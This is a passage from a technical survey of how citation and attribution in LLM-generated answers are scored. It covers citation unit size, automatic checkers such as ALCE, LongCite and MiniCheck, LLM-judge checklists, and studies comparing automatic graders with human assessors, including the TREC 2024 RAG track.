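Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger units make precision more lenient, but they argue that this doesn't explain their results. Their main evidence is that recall peaked before the largest unit size in 15 of the 16 settings. The judge reads all the cited text together, so dividing the same text differently shouldn't change the recall score. If larger units simply made scoring easier, recall wouldn't fall as the units grew.

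They also point out that a model could get perfect precision by citing only the most relevant sentence. Models still cited extra sentences, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models naturally work with longer stretches of text.

The recall results show that very large units have a drawback, but they are weaker evidence against small ones. In 7 of the 16 settings, recall was highest with the smallest unit, so better recall can't explain the gain in F1. In 12 settings, recall peaked at a smaller size than F1 did, as one would expect if lenient precision were shifting the F1 peak toward larger units.

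When a model cites irrelevant sentences alongside a relevant one, it has made a mistake, and grouping them all into one unit hides that mistake. The extra citations therefore don't show that precision is unfair to small units.

Some of the benefit appears to be real. For the two largest models, on statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, recall and F1 both peaked at units of four sentences for Llama-70B and eight for GPT-OSS-120B. The gains in F1 probably overstate the benefit, but the published scores don't show by how much. One way to find out would be to group the sentences a model has already cited into larger units and score them again, since any increase would come only from how citations are counted.

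### What a benchmark should fix and report

A benchmark should score every system in the same unit, whatever size of passage the system cites. If that unit is the sentence, both ways of citing sentences 3, 4, 7 and 8 get a precision of 3/4. Characters would work too. The benchmark should still judge support from all the cited text together, because sentence 4 may be useless without sentence 3.

The benchmark should then report the size of the cited units, the number of citations per statement and the total amount of cited text. If it requires all systems to use one unit size, it should repeat the test with at least one other size to see whether the ranking holds. If developers can choose the size, they should choose it using questions that aren't used for scoring, as in the test with half of the questions held back.

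These measures still can't show which size is best for readers. To find out, researchers would have to record how quickly and accurately people check the same answers against the same evidence, presented in units of different sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring both speed and accuracy, and such a study might confirm what they noticed when rating 200 statements themselves. They often had to read beyond the citation when units were one or two sentences long, and most of the work was finding the relevant part when units had 16 or more.

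A system could use a different size for each purpose by citing a passage long enough to support the answer and highlighting the exact words within it. For the bridge answer, it could cite sentences 3–4 and 7–8 but leave sentence 8 unhighlighted. The benchmark could then score the cited passages for support and the highlighted text for precision and recall.

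## How do automatic metrics score attribution?

Human ratings are expensive. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts their cost in Liu and colleagues' study of search engines at about a dollar for each combination of question, answer and source. Many evaluations therefore use software instead. An automatic metric usually has a checker, which compares part of the answer with part of the source, and a scoring rule, which turns many comparisons into recall, precision or a pass rate.

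| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Answer and source text | Share of words or phrases in common |
| Embedding similarity | Answer and source text | Score for closeness in meaning |
| Entailment model | Cited text and a statement | Whether the statement follows |
| Trained checker | Document and a sentence | Support score with a cutoff |
| Claim splitting | A sentence | Short claims for another checker |
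| LLM judge | Answer, source and written instructions | Label, grade or yes/no answers |

### Counting shared words

The simplest checkers count words. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, use two such measures for an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents:

answer coverage = shared words / words in the answer

document focus = shared words / words in the document

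The bridge answer is "Harrow Bridge reopened in May 2019 after repairs costing 12 million dollars." Ten of its 12 words appear in the source (all but "after" and "costing"), so answer coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. The source has 50 words, so document focus is 10/50, or 0.20. If the software compares the answer with only sentences 3, 4 and 7, coverage stays the same and focus rises to 10/15, or 0.67. Document focus can therefore roughly approximate highlight precision without human annotation.

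Changing one word gives the false claim "Harrow Bridge closed in May 2019 after repairs costing 12 million dollars," but coverage is still 10/12 because "closed" appears in sentence 3.

Kabra and colleagues also count shared sequences of 2, 3, 5 and 10 words, so that longer stretches of copied text score higher. These counts don't distinguish the true and false answers here, because each shares 6 of its 11 two-word sequences with the source, 3 of its 10 three-word sequences, and none of the longer ones.

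Overlap works better when a system is supposed to copy. In EvidenT, one model call copies passages, and software compares their five-word sequences with the cited document. The software keeps a passage if more than 70% of its sequences match and trims it if fewer do. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents. Another model call then writes the answer from the remaining passages.

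With the larger of two models, 98% of the ten-word sequences in answers to about 500 real queries appeared in the cited documents, compared with 32% for ordinary prompting. Some of that gain is to be expected, since the filter and the metric both reward exact copying. Kabra and colleagues say they did not design the system for heavily paraphrased answers, and a good paraphrase could score close to zero on the longer sequences.

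They also run a simpler check of whether each cited web address belongs to a document the system retrieved. With ordinary prompting, 18% of the larger model's answers and 31% of the smaller model's failed. The check detects invented or misplaced links but doesn't test whether the document supports the answer.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity penalizes paraphrase less. A model turns each text into a vector, as a retriever does, and software measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. "Costing" and "cost" count as similar even though the words differ.

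Kabra and colleagues use a related tool called a cross-encoder, which takes both texts at once and returns a relevance score. They cut the answer and the document into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and report two numbers:

- **SemMax** is the highest score for any pair of an answer window and a document window.
- **SemRecall** takes the best document window for each answer window and averages those scores.

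With the smaller model and ordinary prompting, SemMax was 3.28 and SemRecall was −0.39, so parts of the answers matched the documents well and other parts did not. EvidenT raised the scores to 5.36 and 4.39. These scores have no fixed scale, so they are useful for comparing systems but don't show how high a score must be to count as support.

An answer can also be similar to a source sentence that doesn't support it. "Harrow Bridge did not reopen in May 2019" is about the same event as sentence 4 and could easily score well against it, as could an answer with the wrong year.

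Scoring by window can also hide a missing fact. The whole bridge source fits in one window, so a single score covers both the date and the cost, and a missing cost may barely change that score. In a long document, SemRecall matches each answer window with only one document window, so it can't combine facts from distant passages.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is a more direct test of support. It estimates whether a statement follows from the cited text.

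Bohnet and colleagues used a version of AutoAIS that is a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on several datasets for inference and fact-checking. Given a question, an answer and a passage, it outputs the probability that the passage entails the answer. They count an answer as attributable if this probability is 0.5 or higher, and a system's score is the share of its answers that are attributable. They recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems, but not for judging individual answers.

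With only two possible results, the model can't separate contradictions from gaps in the source.

Yue and colleagues add a third label in a framework called AttrScore:

- **Attributable:** The source fully supports the answer.
- **Extrapolatory:** The source doesn't contain enough information to check the answer.
- **Contradictory:** The answer conflicts with the source.

In one example, a search engine gives Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 as 4.31%, but the cited page gives 3.81%, so the answer is contradictory. An answer about gas prices in California is extrapolatory if the cited page has only national prices.

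Yue and colleagues tried both prompting LLMs and fine-tuning smaller models. Few people had labeled real attribution errors, so they created training examples from existing question-answering data. In the bridge example, changing May to June in the answer would make a contradictory case, as would changing the month in the source instead. Pairing the answer with a related passage that doesn't contain it would make an extrapolatory case. They built one of their test sets the same way, and 84% of the 50 examples they checked by hand had the right label.

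The evaluators often ignored numbers, missed clues in the surrounding text, and failed at symbolic operations such as calculations. An answer like the one about George Harrison's age would be hard for them to judge, because verifying it requires subtracting one date from another.

AttrScore also compares each statement with one source at a time. If the bridge answer cites one page with the date and another with the cost, both citations count as extrapolatory, even though the two pages together support the whole answer.

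Joining the pages solves this problem, but *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that the joined text may be longer than an entailment model can process. A well-supported statement may then fail because the software cuts off the evidence or because the rest of the text makes the model less accurate.

### Checkers trained on harder examples

Attribution often involves checking several facts against several sentences, but older inference datasets rarely require a model to do this. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models trained specifically for this task. The most accurate has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost.

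Its training data comes from GPT-4. One method starts with a claim and works backward to a document:

1. Split the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. Write a document that contains all of these sentences.
4. Leave out one sentence and write the document again, so that it no longer supports the claim.

Sentences 3 and 4 of the bridge source would be a suitable pair, since both are needed to show when Harrow Bridge reopened. A model trained on documents with and without sentence 3 has to learn that the name matters.

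The other method begins with real documents. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document, and the software then removes sentences one by one to find which ones the summary depends on. The developers combined about 14,000 examples from the two methods with 21,000 from an existing inference dataset.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a transcript of a discussion about airlines. A summary of the transcript says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert disagrees about labor but accepts the point about weather. Most of the summary is right, so a checker has to notice that the disagreement covers only one of the two causes.

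MiniCheck takes one document and one sentence and returns a score, and a score above 0.5 usually counts as support. If there are several documents, the highest score decides the result. This assumes that a single document can support the whole sentence. If one page has the date of a bridge's reopening and another has the cost, a sentence that states both fails unless the evaluator joins the pages first. The MiniCheck paper suggests joining documents where necessary, but says its test data didn't require it.

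The model receives the sentence without the rest of the answer, so someone must first replace unclear pronouns. Like AutoAIS, the model doesn't distinguish between a source that contradicts the sentence and one that lacks the information to support it.

### Splitting sentences into claims

In another approach, an LLM splits each sentence into simpler claims, and an entailment model or another checker tests them one at a time. The bridge answer becomes "Harrow Bridge reopened in May 2019" and "Repairs to Harrow Bridge cost 12 million dollars." If the system cites only sentences 3 and 4, the first claim passes and the second fails.

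Splitting an answer into separate claims can require a lot of checking. *MiniCheck* gives the example of FActScore, a method for checking biographies written by LLMs. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, and comparing each one with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. MiniCheck reached GPT-4's accuracy without splitting, so an evaluator who needs only a verdict on each sentence may not need to split. Splitting is still useful for showing a reader which detail lacks support.

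*ALiiCE* uses claims to score citations that appear in the middle of a sentence. If a sentence gives a date and a cost, each followed by a citation, such a metric can test the first citation against the date and the second against the cost, instead of testing both against the whole sentence.

However, splitting an answer into claims can remove the connection between them. Suppose an answer says that the bridge reopened in May 2019 because the repairs cost 12 million dollars. The source supports the date and the cost, so both claims pass, but nothing in it supports the causal link. An evaluator has to keep that link as a separate claim.

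A claim can also lose the names in it. If the second claim is shortened to "Repairs cost 12 million dollars", sentence 7 alone supports it, even if that sentence is about a different bridge.

### How ALCE scores citations

An evaluator needs a rule for combining a checker's judgments of support. Many later benchmarks adapted the rules of ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). ALCE has 3,000 questions from three datasets. Systems answer them and cite passages of about 100 words, with at most three citations for each statement, which is usually a sentence.

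The checker is the same kind of entailment model as in AutoAIS. For a statement s with a set of citations C, let φ(text, s) be 1 if the model judges that the text entails the statement, and 0 if not. Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

φ(c, s) = 0

φ(all passages in C except c, joined, s) = 1

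A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages still support the statement without it. A citation's precision is 1 if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A response's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

We can apply this to the bridge answer by treating each sentence of the source as a passage, allowing four citations instead of three, and assuming the entailment model makes no mistakes. No single sentence supports the whole answer, so the result depends on what happens when the software removes each one.

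| Sentence removed | Do the rest suffice, citing 3, 4, 7 and 8? | Do the rest suffice, citing 3, 4, 7 and 9? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (name) | No | No |
| 4 (date) | No | No |
| 7 (cost) | No | Yes |
| 8 (grant) | Yes | Not cited |
| 9 (cost again) | Not cited | Yes |

Both sets of citations support the answer, so recall is 1 in each case. With sentences 3, 4, 7 and 8, only sentence 8, about the grant, is irrelevant, so precision is 3/4. With sentences 3, 4, 7 and 9, precision is 2/4. Sentences 7 and 9 both give the cost, so the answer is still supported if either one is removed, and the software counts both as irrelevant.

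This is a defect of the removal rule. The answer needs one of the two sentences, and removing both would reduce recall to 0. But the rule removes only one sentence at a time, so repeating correct evidence lowers the system's score more than adding an irrelevant sentence does.

Gao and colleagues didn't intend their rule to penalize redundant citations. They point out that writers often cite several sources to make a claim more credible, and that readers may want this for something like medical advice. The rule allows several citations when each source supports the entire statement alone. They acknowledge that the rule wrongly penalizes a source that supports part of the statement if the other sources cover the same part.

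Liu and colleagues' human rating rule avoids the problem. Sentences 3, 4, 7 and 9 each give partial support and together give full support, so all four count. Gao and colleagues couldn't automate that rule in 2023 because no available model could reliably recognize partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to do it, but the results were poor.

Splitting the answer into claims may not help either. The claim that repairs to Harrow Bridge cost 12 million dollars still needs the name from sentence 3. If the system cites sentences 3, 7 and 9 for that claim, the software can again remove either 7 or 9.

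Passage format also affects the result. ALCE puts each passage's title before its text. If the bridge source were titled "Harrow Bridge", a lenient model might accept sentence 4 as support for the date without sentence 3.

An answer can have a high citation score without being useful. Gao and colleagues tested a shortcut that used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. On one dataset, its citation recall was 98.7%, compared with 73.6% for ChatGPT. But the copied text contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers. ALCE therefore also measures correctness and fluency.

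### How LongCite scores citations

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) kept the general approach but replaced the entailment model with GPT-4o. The answers it evaluated were about documents of up to 100,000 words or characters and cited single sentences or runs of sentences. GPT-4o scores recall as 1, 0.5 or 0 when all the cited text together gives a statement full, partial or no support. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. Wang and colleagues later used the same rules to compare citation sizes. *LongCite* also reports citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited piece of text.

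There is no removal test, and a citation can earn credit even if the statement lacks full support. Under the two sets of rules, the bridge answer would receive these scores:

| Cited sentences | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | LongCite recall | LongCite precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 7 | 1 | 3/3 | 1 | 3/3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0/2 | 0.5 | 2/2 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 | 1 | 2/4 | 1 | 4/4 |
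| 1 to 10 as one passage | 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 1/1 |

For the LongCite columns, we assume that the judge accepts sentence 4 as partial support. A strict judge might reject it after seeing only "It reopened in May 2019". A system can avoid this risk by citing sentences 3 and 4 as one run.

The last row shows why Zhang and colleagues report citation length. Citing the whole source gives perfect recall and precision, but the citation is 50 words long instead of 5. In their tests, GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences. LongCite-8B, a much smaller model they trained to cite sentences, averaged 85 tokens and had a higher F1 (72.0 versus 65.6).

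Length is the average number of words per citation, so it doesn't measure the total amount of text the reader has to check. If the system cites all ten bridge sentences separately, the average is still five words, but precision is low because most of the sentences are irrelevant.

ALCE gives a statement without citations a recall of 0. LongCite gives it a recall of 1 if its judge classifies the statement as an introduction, a transition, or a summary of or inference from earlier parts of the answer, and 0 otherwise.

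ALCE's rule, like Liu and colleagues', can penalize harmless sentences, while LongCite's can raise the score of an answer that lacks evidence. Suppose the bridge answer cites only sentences 3 and 4, which gives it a LongCite recall of 0.5, and the system adds, "In summary, the bridge is open again." If the judge classifies this sentence as a summary, average recall rises to 0.75, although the evidence for the cost is still missing.

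### LLM judges and what they count as support

The instructions for an LLM judge can be very short. In *Document Attribution*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) give the model a question, a response, a claim and a reference, and ask for a yes or no on whether the reference entails the claim. They don't specify how much paraphrase or inference to allow, which leaves that judgment to the model. An LLM might also accept a claim because the fact was in its training data, much as an expert rater can fill a gap in a source without noticing.

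A checklist makes the standard explicit by having the judge answer several yes/no questions about the response. In the strictest version, the response passes only if every answer is yes. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (October 2026), Asgari, Ying and colleagues tested how much the questions matter. One test used 160 responses, half of them faithful to their sources, from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported content in LLM answers and summaries.

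An LLM wrote ten general checks and ranked them by importance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the responses using either some of the checks or none.

| Instructions | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Top 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Top 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The full checklist caught slightly more unfaithful responses than the top three checks, but it rejected more than half of the faithful ones. One check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, by itself rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions. Another, which prohibited merging passages into a new claim, rejected 15 to 17 of the 40. Answering a question from several passages often requires some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

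In one example, the question was why the software company Oracle has two chief executives. According to the passages, its founder stepped down and named two people to replace him. An answer that gave this as the reason failed the checklist, even though the annotators considered it faithful.

Asgari and colleagues then had an LLM revise the checklist after seeing 48 of the responses with their human labels. The new version requires every substantive claim to be traceable to something the source states or reasonably implies. It lists what counts as traceable:

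- paraphrasing the source
- light connecting words
- small, obvious elaborations of a term in the source
- a sensible conclusion that the source clearly points toward

A separate check rejects new details such as names, numbers and dates. Under these rules, the bridge answer may change "Repairs cost" to "after repairs costing", because sentences 3 and 4 make the order of events clear, but it may not add that the bridge was closed for a year.

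On the 112 responses that the LLM had not seen during the revision, the new checklist passed 71.4% of the faithful ones, up from 42.9%. It caught 89.3% of the unfaithful ones, down slightly from 91.1%. But when an LLM reviewed the new checklist for gaps and ambiguities without seeing any labels, the resulting checklist was stricter again and passed only 46.4% of the faithful responses.

Requiring a response to pass every check is part of the problem. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 5% of good responses, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good responses pass all ten (0.95¹⁰). When the judge read the original ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses instead of 41.2%.

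To find which checks cause wrong rejections, Asgari and colleagues divide the blame for each wrongly rejected response equally among the checks it failed. If it failed three checks, each gets a third of the blame. They divide the credit for rejecting bad responses in the same way. A check with a lot of blame and little credit is a good candidate for removal.

Their revised checklist measures faithfulness to the source as a whole, which isn't quite the same as attribution. One check explicitly allows a wrong passage number if the content is correct, so the bridge answer could still pass if it cited the sentence about schoolchildren for the cost. Another allows slight errors in peripheral details, which might be reasonable for a news summary but not for a contract. An evaluator adapting the checklist for citations would need to add a check that the cited passage itself supports the claim.

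### Which methods do evaluators use now?

The scoring rules from 2023 and 2024 have outlasted the models that first applied them. For example, Wang and colleagues kept LongCite's prompts in 2026 but replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. Other recent graders also change the rules, such as CiteEval, which lists the edits a set of citations needs.

LLM judges are more flexible, since they can recognize partial support and follow written rules about inference. Entailment models and small trained checkers are useful when there are so many statements that judging them with an LLM would cost too much. Word overlap suits systems that are meant to quote their sources.

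No single checker is best for every kind of text. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), a study of questions about long documents, compared three checkers against labels from two annotators on 200 examples from each of three datasets. MiniCheck did best on questions about scientific papers, while the entailment model behind AutoAIS did best on Google queries and government reports. The study then used the best checker for each dataset.

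Developers can also use a checker inside a system, for instance to pick the passage most likely to support an answer. That makes it a poor choice for evaluating the system, because it would be scoring passages it had selected. Bohnet and colleagues reported only human ratings for systems that used AutoAIS internally.

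## How well do automatic graders agree with people?

Researchers judge how far to trust an automatic grader by comparing its labels with human labels. Agreement varies widely. An entailment model that does well on short factual answers can do no better than chance on long ones. An LLM judge that often disagrees with people about individual sentences can still rank whole systems in nearly the same order as people do.

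### AttributionBench and its errors

By 2024, several groups had published human labels for attribution, but they used different categories, so nobody could compare graders across them. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined samples from seven of these datasets and reduced every label to "attributable" or "not attributable", with equal numbers of each. Four datasets supplied 13,322 training examples and 1,610 test examples: Liu and colleagues' dataset (called Stanford-GenSearch here), ExpertQA (Malaviya and colleagues), AttributedQA (Bohnet and colleagues) and LFQA (Chen and colleagues). The other three supplied 1,686 more test examples, to show how well graders perform on unfamiliar data.

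The main score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 for the two labels. Random guessing would score about 50%. After training on the examples, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on the four familiar datasets and 81.9% on the unfamiliar ones. Its scores on the familiar datasets ranged from 61.1% on ExpertQA to 83.9% on AttributedQA and LFQA.

Changing the prompt helped little. Stricter instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. Adding the question to the prompt didn't help either, because the model sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering the question, which the "according to" test doesn't require.

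Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by a version of GPT-3.5 that explained its reasoning but had not been trained for this task. In 66% of them, the model overlooked a detail or drew the wrong inference from one. For example, a source described a man as a party leader who seemed to have fallen out of favor with the regime, and the model accepted the claim that he became a traitor.

Another 26.8% arose because the model received only an extract of the web page, while the annotators had often read the whole page. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract said that by 2026, Ireland would not have been in "the finals" since a campaign 24 years earlier. The annotators accepted the claim and the model rejected it. Li and colleagues blame the label, because they think the extract can't establish the claim. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the annotators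 had a good case, even though the extract doesn't name the competition. When the grader and the label disagree like this, it isn't always clear which is wrong.

### Partial support and combined evidence

A yes/no test can't show whether a grader recognizes partial support. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CAQA, a dataset of 161,174 examples, to test this in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* They started from a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact links two things, such as a film and its director. For each question, they took the facts that lead to the answer and had ChatGPT write them out as cited text. Deleting a fact gave partial support, replacing the answer gave a contradiction, and switching to unrelated facts gave an irrelevant citation.

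Among models not trained on CAQA, GPT-4 was the best at recognizing partial support, but its F1 for that label was only 0.46, or 0.52 when the prompt included examples. Its F1 for full support was 0.77 without examples and 0.79 with them. Graders often mistook partial support for full support. For example, the answer to who plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You* is Heath Ledger, but the cited text lists him in the cast without naming his role. Hu and colleagues found that shared keywords often misled graders in such cases.

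GPT-4 also did worse when it had to combine evidence. With examples in the prompt, it scored 0.75 when one citation was enough and 0.49 when the answer depended on a chain of facts, like the date in the bridge example (sentences 3 and 4). Hu and colleagues conclude that graders do worse on complex evidence, but in their results this is mainly true of the GPT models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.63 on single citations and 0.64 on chains.

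Training on CAQA raised most models' scores above 0.9 on its own test questions. But on 215 hand-labeled examples from ALCE, a trained model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.38 overall and 0.24 on partial support. The trained models had probably learned patterns specific to the generated text.

### Does a good grader stay good on new data?

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, researchers at Amazon Web Services tested this with eight automatic scorers. One counted shared words, two compared embeddings, and one combined word overlap with embeddings. BERTScore compared a language model's representations of the individual tokens in the two texts. The other three were MiniCheck and two entailment models, one trained on MNLI, a general inference dataset, and the other on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

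The researchers kept three tasks apart because evaluators often confuse them:

- finding the passage that an answer came from
- judging whether a generated answer is supported by the text it cites
- checking short, edited claims against evidence

The best kind of scorer depended on the task. In one test, embeddings picked out the right passage from others with similar wording 93% of the time, while an entailment model did so only 59% of the time. On the edited claims, the entailment models and MiniCheck did far better than the other scorers.

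The measure for the two tasks that involve support was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the scorer gives a randomly chosen supported statement a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. If two supported statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the scorer puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a scorer with a high AUROC can still give poor pass/fail verdicts if an evaluator sets the cutoff badly.

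The table shows results for generated answers. Its first four datasets are the familiar ones from AttributionBench. HAGRID, a collection of long answers, is one of the benchmark's three unfamiliar sources, and the researchers analyzed it separately.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI model | FEVER model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short answers) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
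| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The MNLI model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. The ranking nearly reversed between the two datasets, with 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers switching order.

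The cause of the failure is unknown. Long answers alone can't explain it, because the MNLI model was again the best scorer on HAGRID. Long evidence might, since the evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, while HAGRID uses short quotations. But doubling the amount of text the model could process made no difference on LFQA, and when the researchers compared evidence of similar length, the model's AUROC was 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. Word overlap also did well on LFQA, so supported answers there may simply reuse more of their sources' wording.

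The failure is also specific to one entailment model. On LFQA, the FEVER model reached 0.72 and MiniCheck reached 0.85, which was not significantly worse than BERTScore.

### The cost of choosing the wrong scorer

Regret measures how much an evaluator loses by not using the best scorer for a dataset. If the best scorer has an AUROC of 0.91 and the chosen one has 0.85, the regret is 0.06. MiniCheck had the lowest average regret over the first four datasets, at 0.044. It wasn't the best scorer on any of them, but its AUROC was never far below the best.

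That makes MiniCheck look like a safe default, but someone who had seen only three of the datasets would not always have chosen it. The researchers tested the obvious rule, which is to pick the scorer with the best average on the datasets seen so far. They held out one dataset at a time and applied the rule to the other three. The published scores show what happens in each case:

| Dataset held out | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
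|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average regret is 0.172, which is worse than the 0.112 from using the MNLI model every time, even counting that model's failure on LFQA. A more cautious rule, which picks the scorer with the smallest worst-case regret, made the same four choices.

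Four datasets are a small basis for generalizing, and ExpertQA adds little because no scorer did well on it. The researchers repeated the test on eight other datasets from a collection assembled by MiniCheck's developers. Four scorers each came first on at least one dataset, and the MNLI model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95. MiniCheck came first on four of the eight, and its average regret was only 0.015. It is a reasonable first choice, but evaluators still need to check it on the data being evaluated.

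### Do LLM judges avoid the problem?

The same researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 on 120 examples from each of these four datasets.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 | Counting unscored items as 0.5 | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| LFQA | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

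The judge stayed well above chance throughout and did much better than the other scorers on ExpertQA. But it cost about 100 times as much, and its scores could vary between runs. It also returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 examples (15%). The saved results don't show whether the cause was a refusal, a cut-off response or a technical fault. If these examples were unusually hard, leaving them out makes the judge look better than it is. Giving each a neutral score of 0.5, as in the third column, lowers the AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03 but doesn't show whether they were harder than the rest.

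The setup may also have hurt the judge, because the software cut the evidence to 1,500 characters. The LFQA average is 321 words, which usually take up more than that.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labeled 160 examples as attributable or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. If each rater said yes half the time, these figures would correspond to raw agreement of about 92% and 74%. Agreement with the human labels also varied by dataset. Claude matched 93% of them on AttributedQA but only 58% on ExpertQA, while GPT-5.4 matched 88% and 63%.

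### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Evaluators sometimes run two LLM judges and treat their agreement as a sign that both are right. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose a system cites sentence 9 of the bridge source, "Bridge repairs totaled $12 million," for the cost of repairing Harrow Bridge. Two models that tend to assume the sentence refers to Harrow Bridge will both accept the citation, but strict human raters would reject it.

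Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, review evidence that LLM judges favor longer passages, shared wording and text in their own style, and that the presence of reasoning sways them even when the reasoning is wrong. Models have similar training and can share these habits. On Stanford-GenSearch, Claude and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.90 with each other but still diverged from the human labels.

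The models may be right and the people wrong in many individual cases, since AttributionBench contains labels that depend on text the grader never saw. But agreement between the models can't establish this, because they would also agree if they shared an error. The only way to find out is to reexamine the disputed cases, which researchers did with data from a large evaluation campaign.

### Human and LLM judgments at TREC

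The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organizes shared tests of search systems. In its 2024 track on RAG, teams submitted systems that answered real search queries with citations. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of trained NIST assessors on 45 sets of answers to 36 queries. Both judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

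For 22 queries, the assessors made 6,742 judgments from scratch. For the other 14, they made 4,165 judgments after seeing GPT-4o's label, which they could change. They agreed with GPT-4o in 56% of cases when working from scratch and in 72% when they saw its label.

The table gives the share of all judgments made from scratch that falls in each combination.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
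|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessor in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. Most disagreements involved the partial label. The kappa for this table works out to about 0.33. If partial support counts as a failure, agreement rises to 74% and kappa to 0.47, about the same as for the newer models on AttributionBench.

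The 72% figure is harder to interpret because seeing GPT-4o's label may have helped assessors notice text they would have missed, or made them less likely to question a plausible mistake. The two conditions also covered different queries. Evaluators who correct a grader's labels this way shouldn't report the resulting agreement as the grader's accuracy.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements from both conditions and had another person judge them from scratch. In the first condition, this person chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time, the assessor's 31% of the time, and the label neither had chosen in the rest. In the second, the person chose GPT-4o's label 52% of the time and the assessor's 37%.

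Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues' longer account, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), describes mistakes by both the human assessors and GPT-4o. One assessor found no support for a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave exactly those ages. Assessors sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes marked full support where there was none, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. GPT-4o sometimes treated police and security specialists as the same, or marked partial support when a passage was only on the same theme.

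So when GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, the human label was often the less well supported one. But even if the extra judge made no mistakes, GPT-4o was right in only about half of these cases, and one more person's opinion isn't conclusive. The sample also included no cases where GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, so it can't show how accurate either was overall or how often both made the same mistake.

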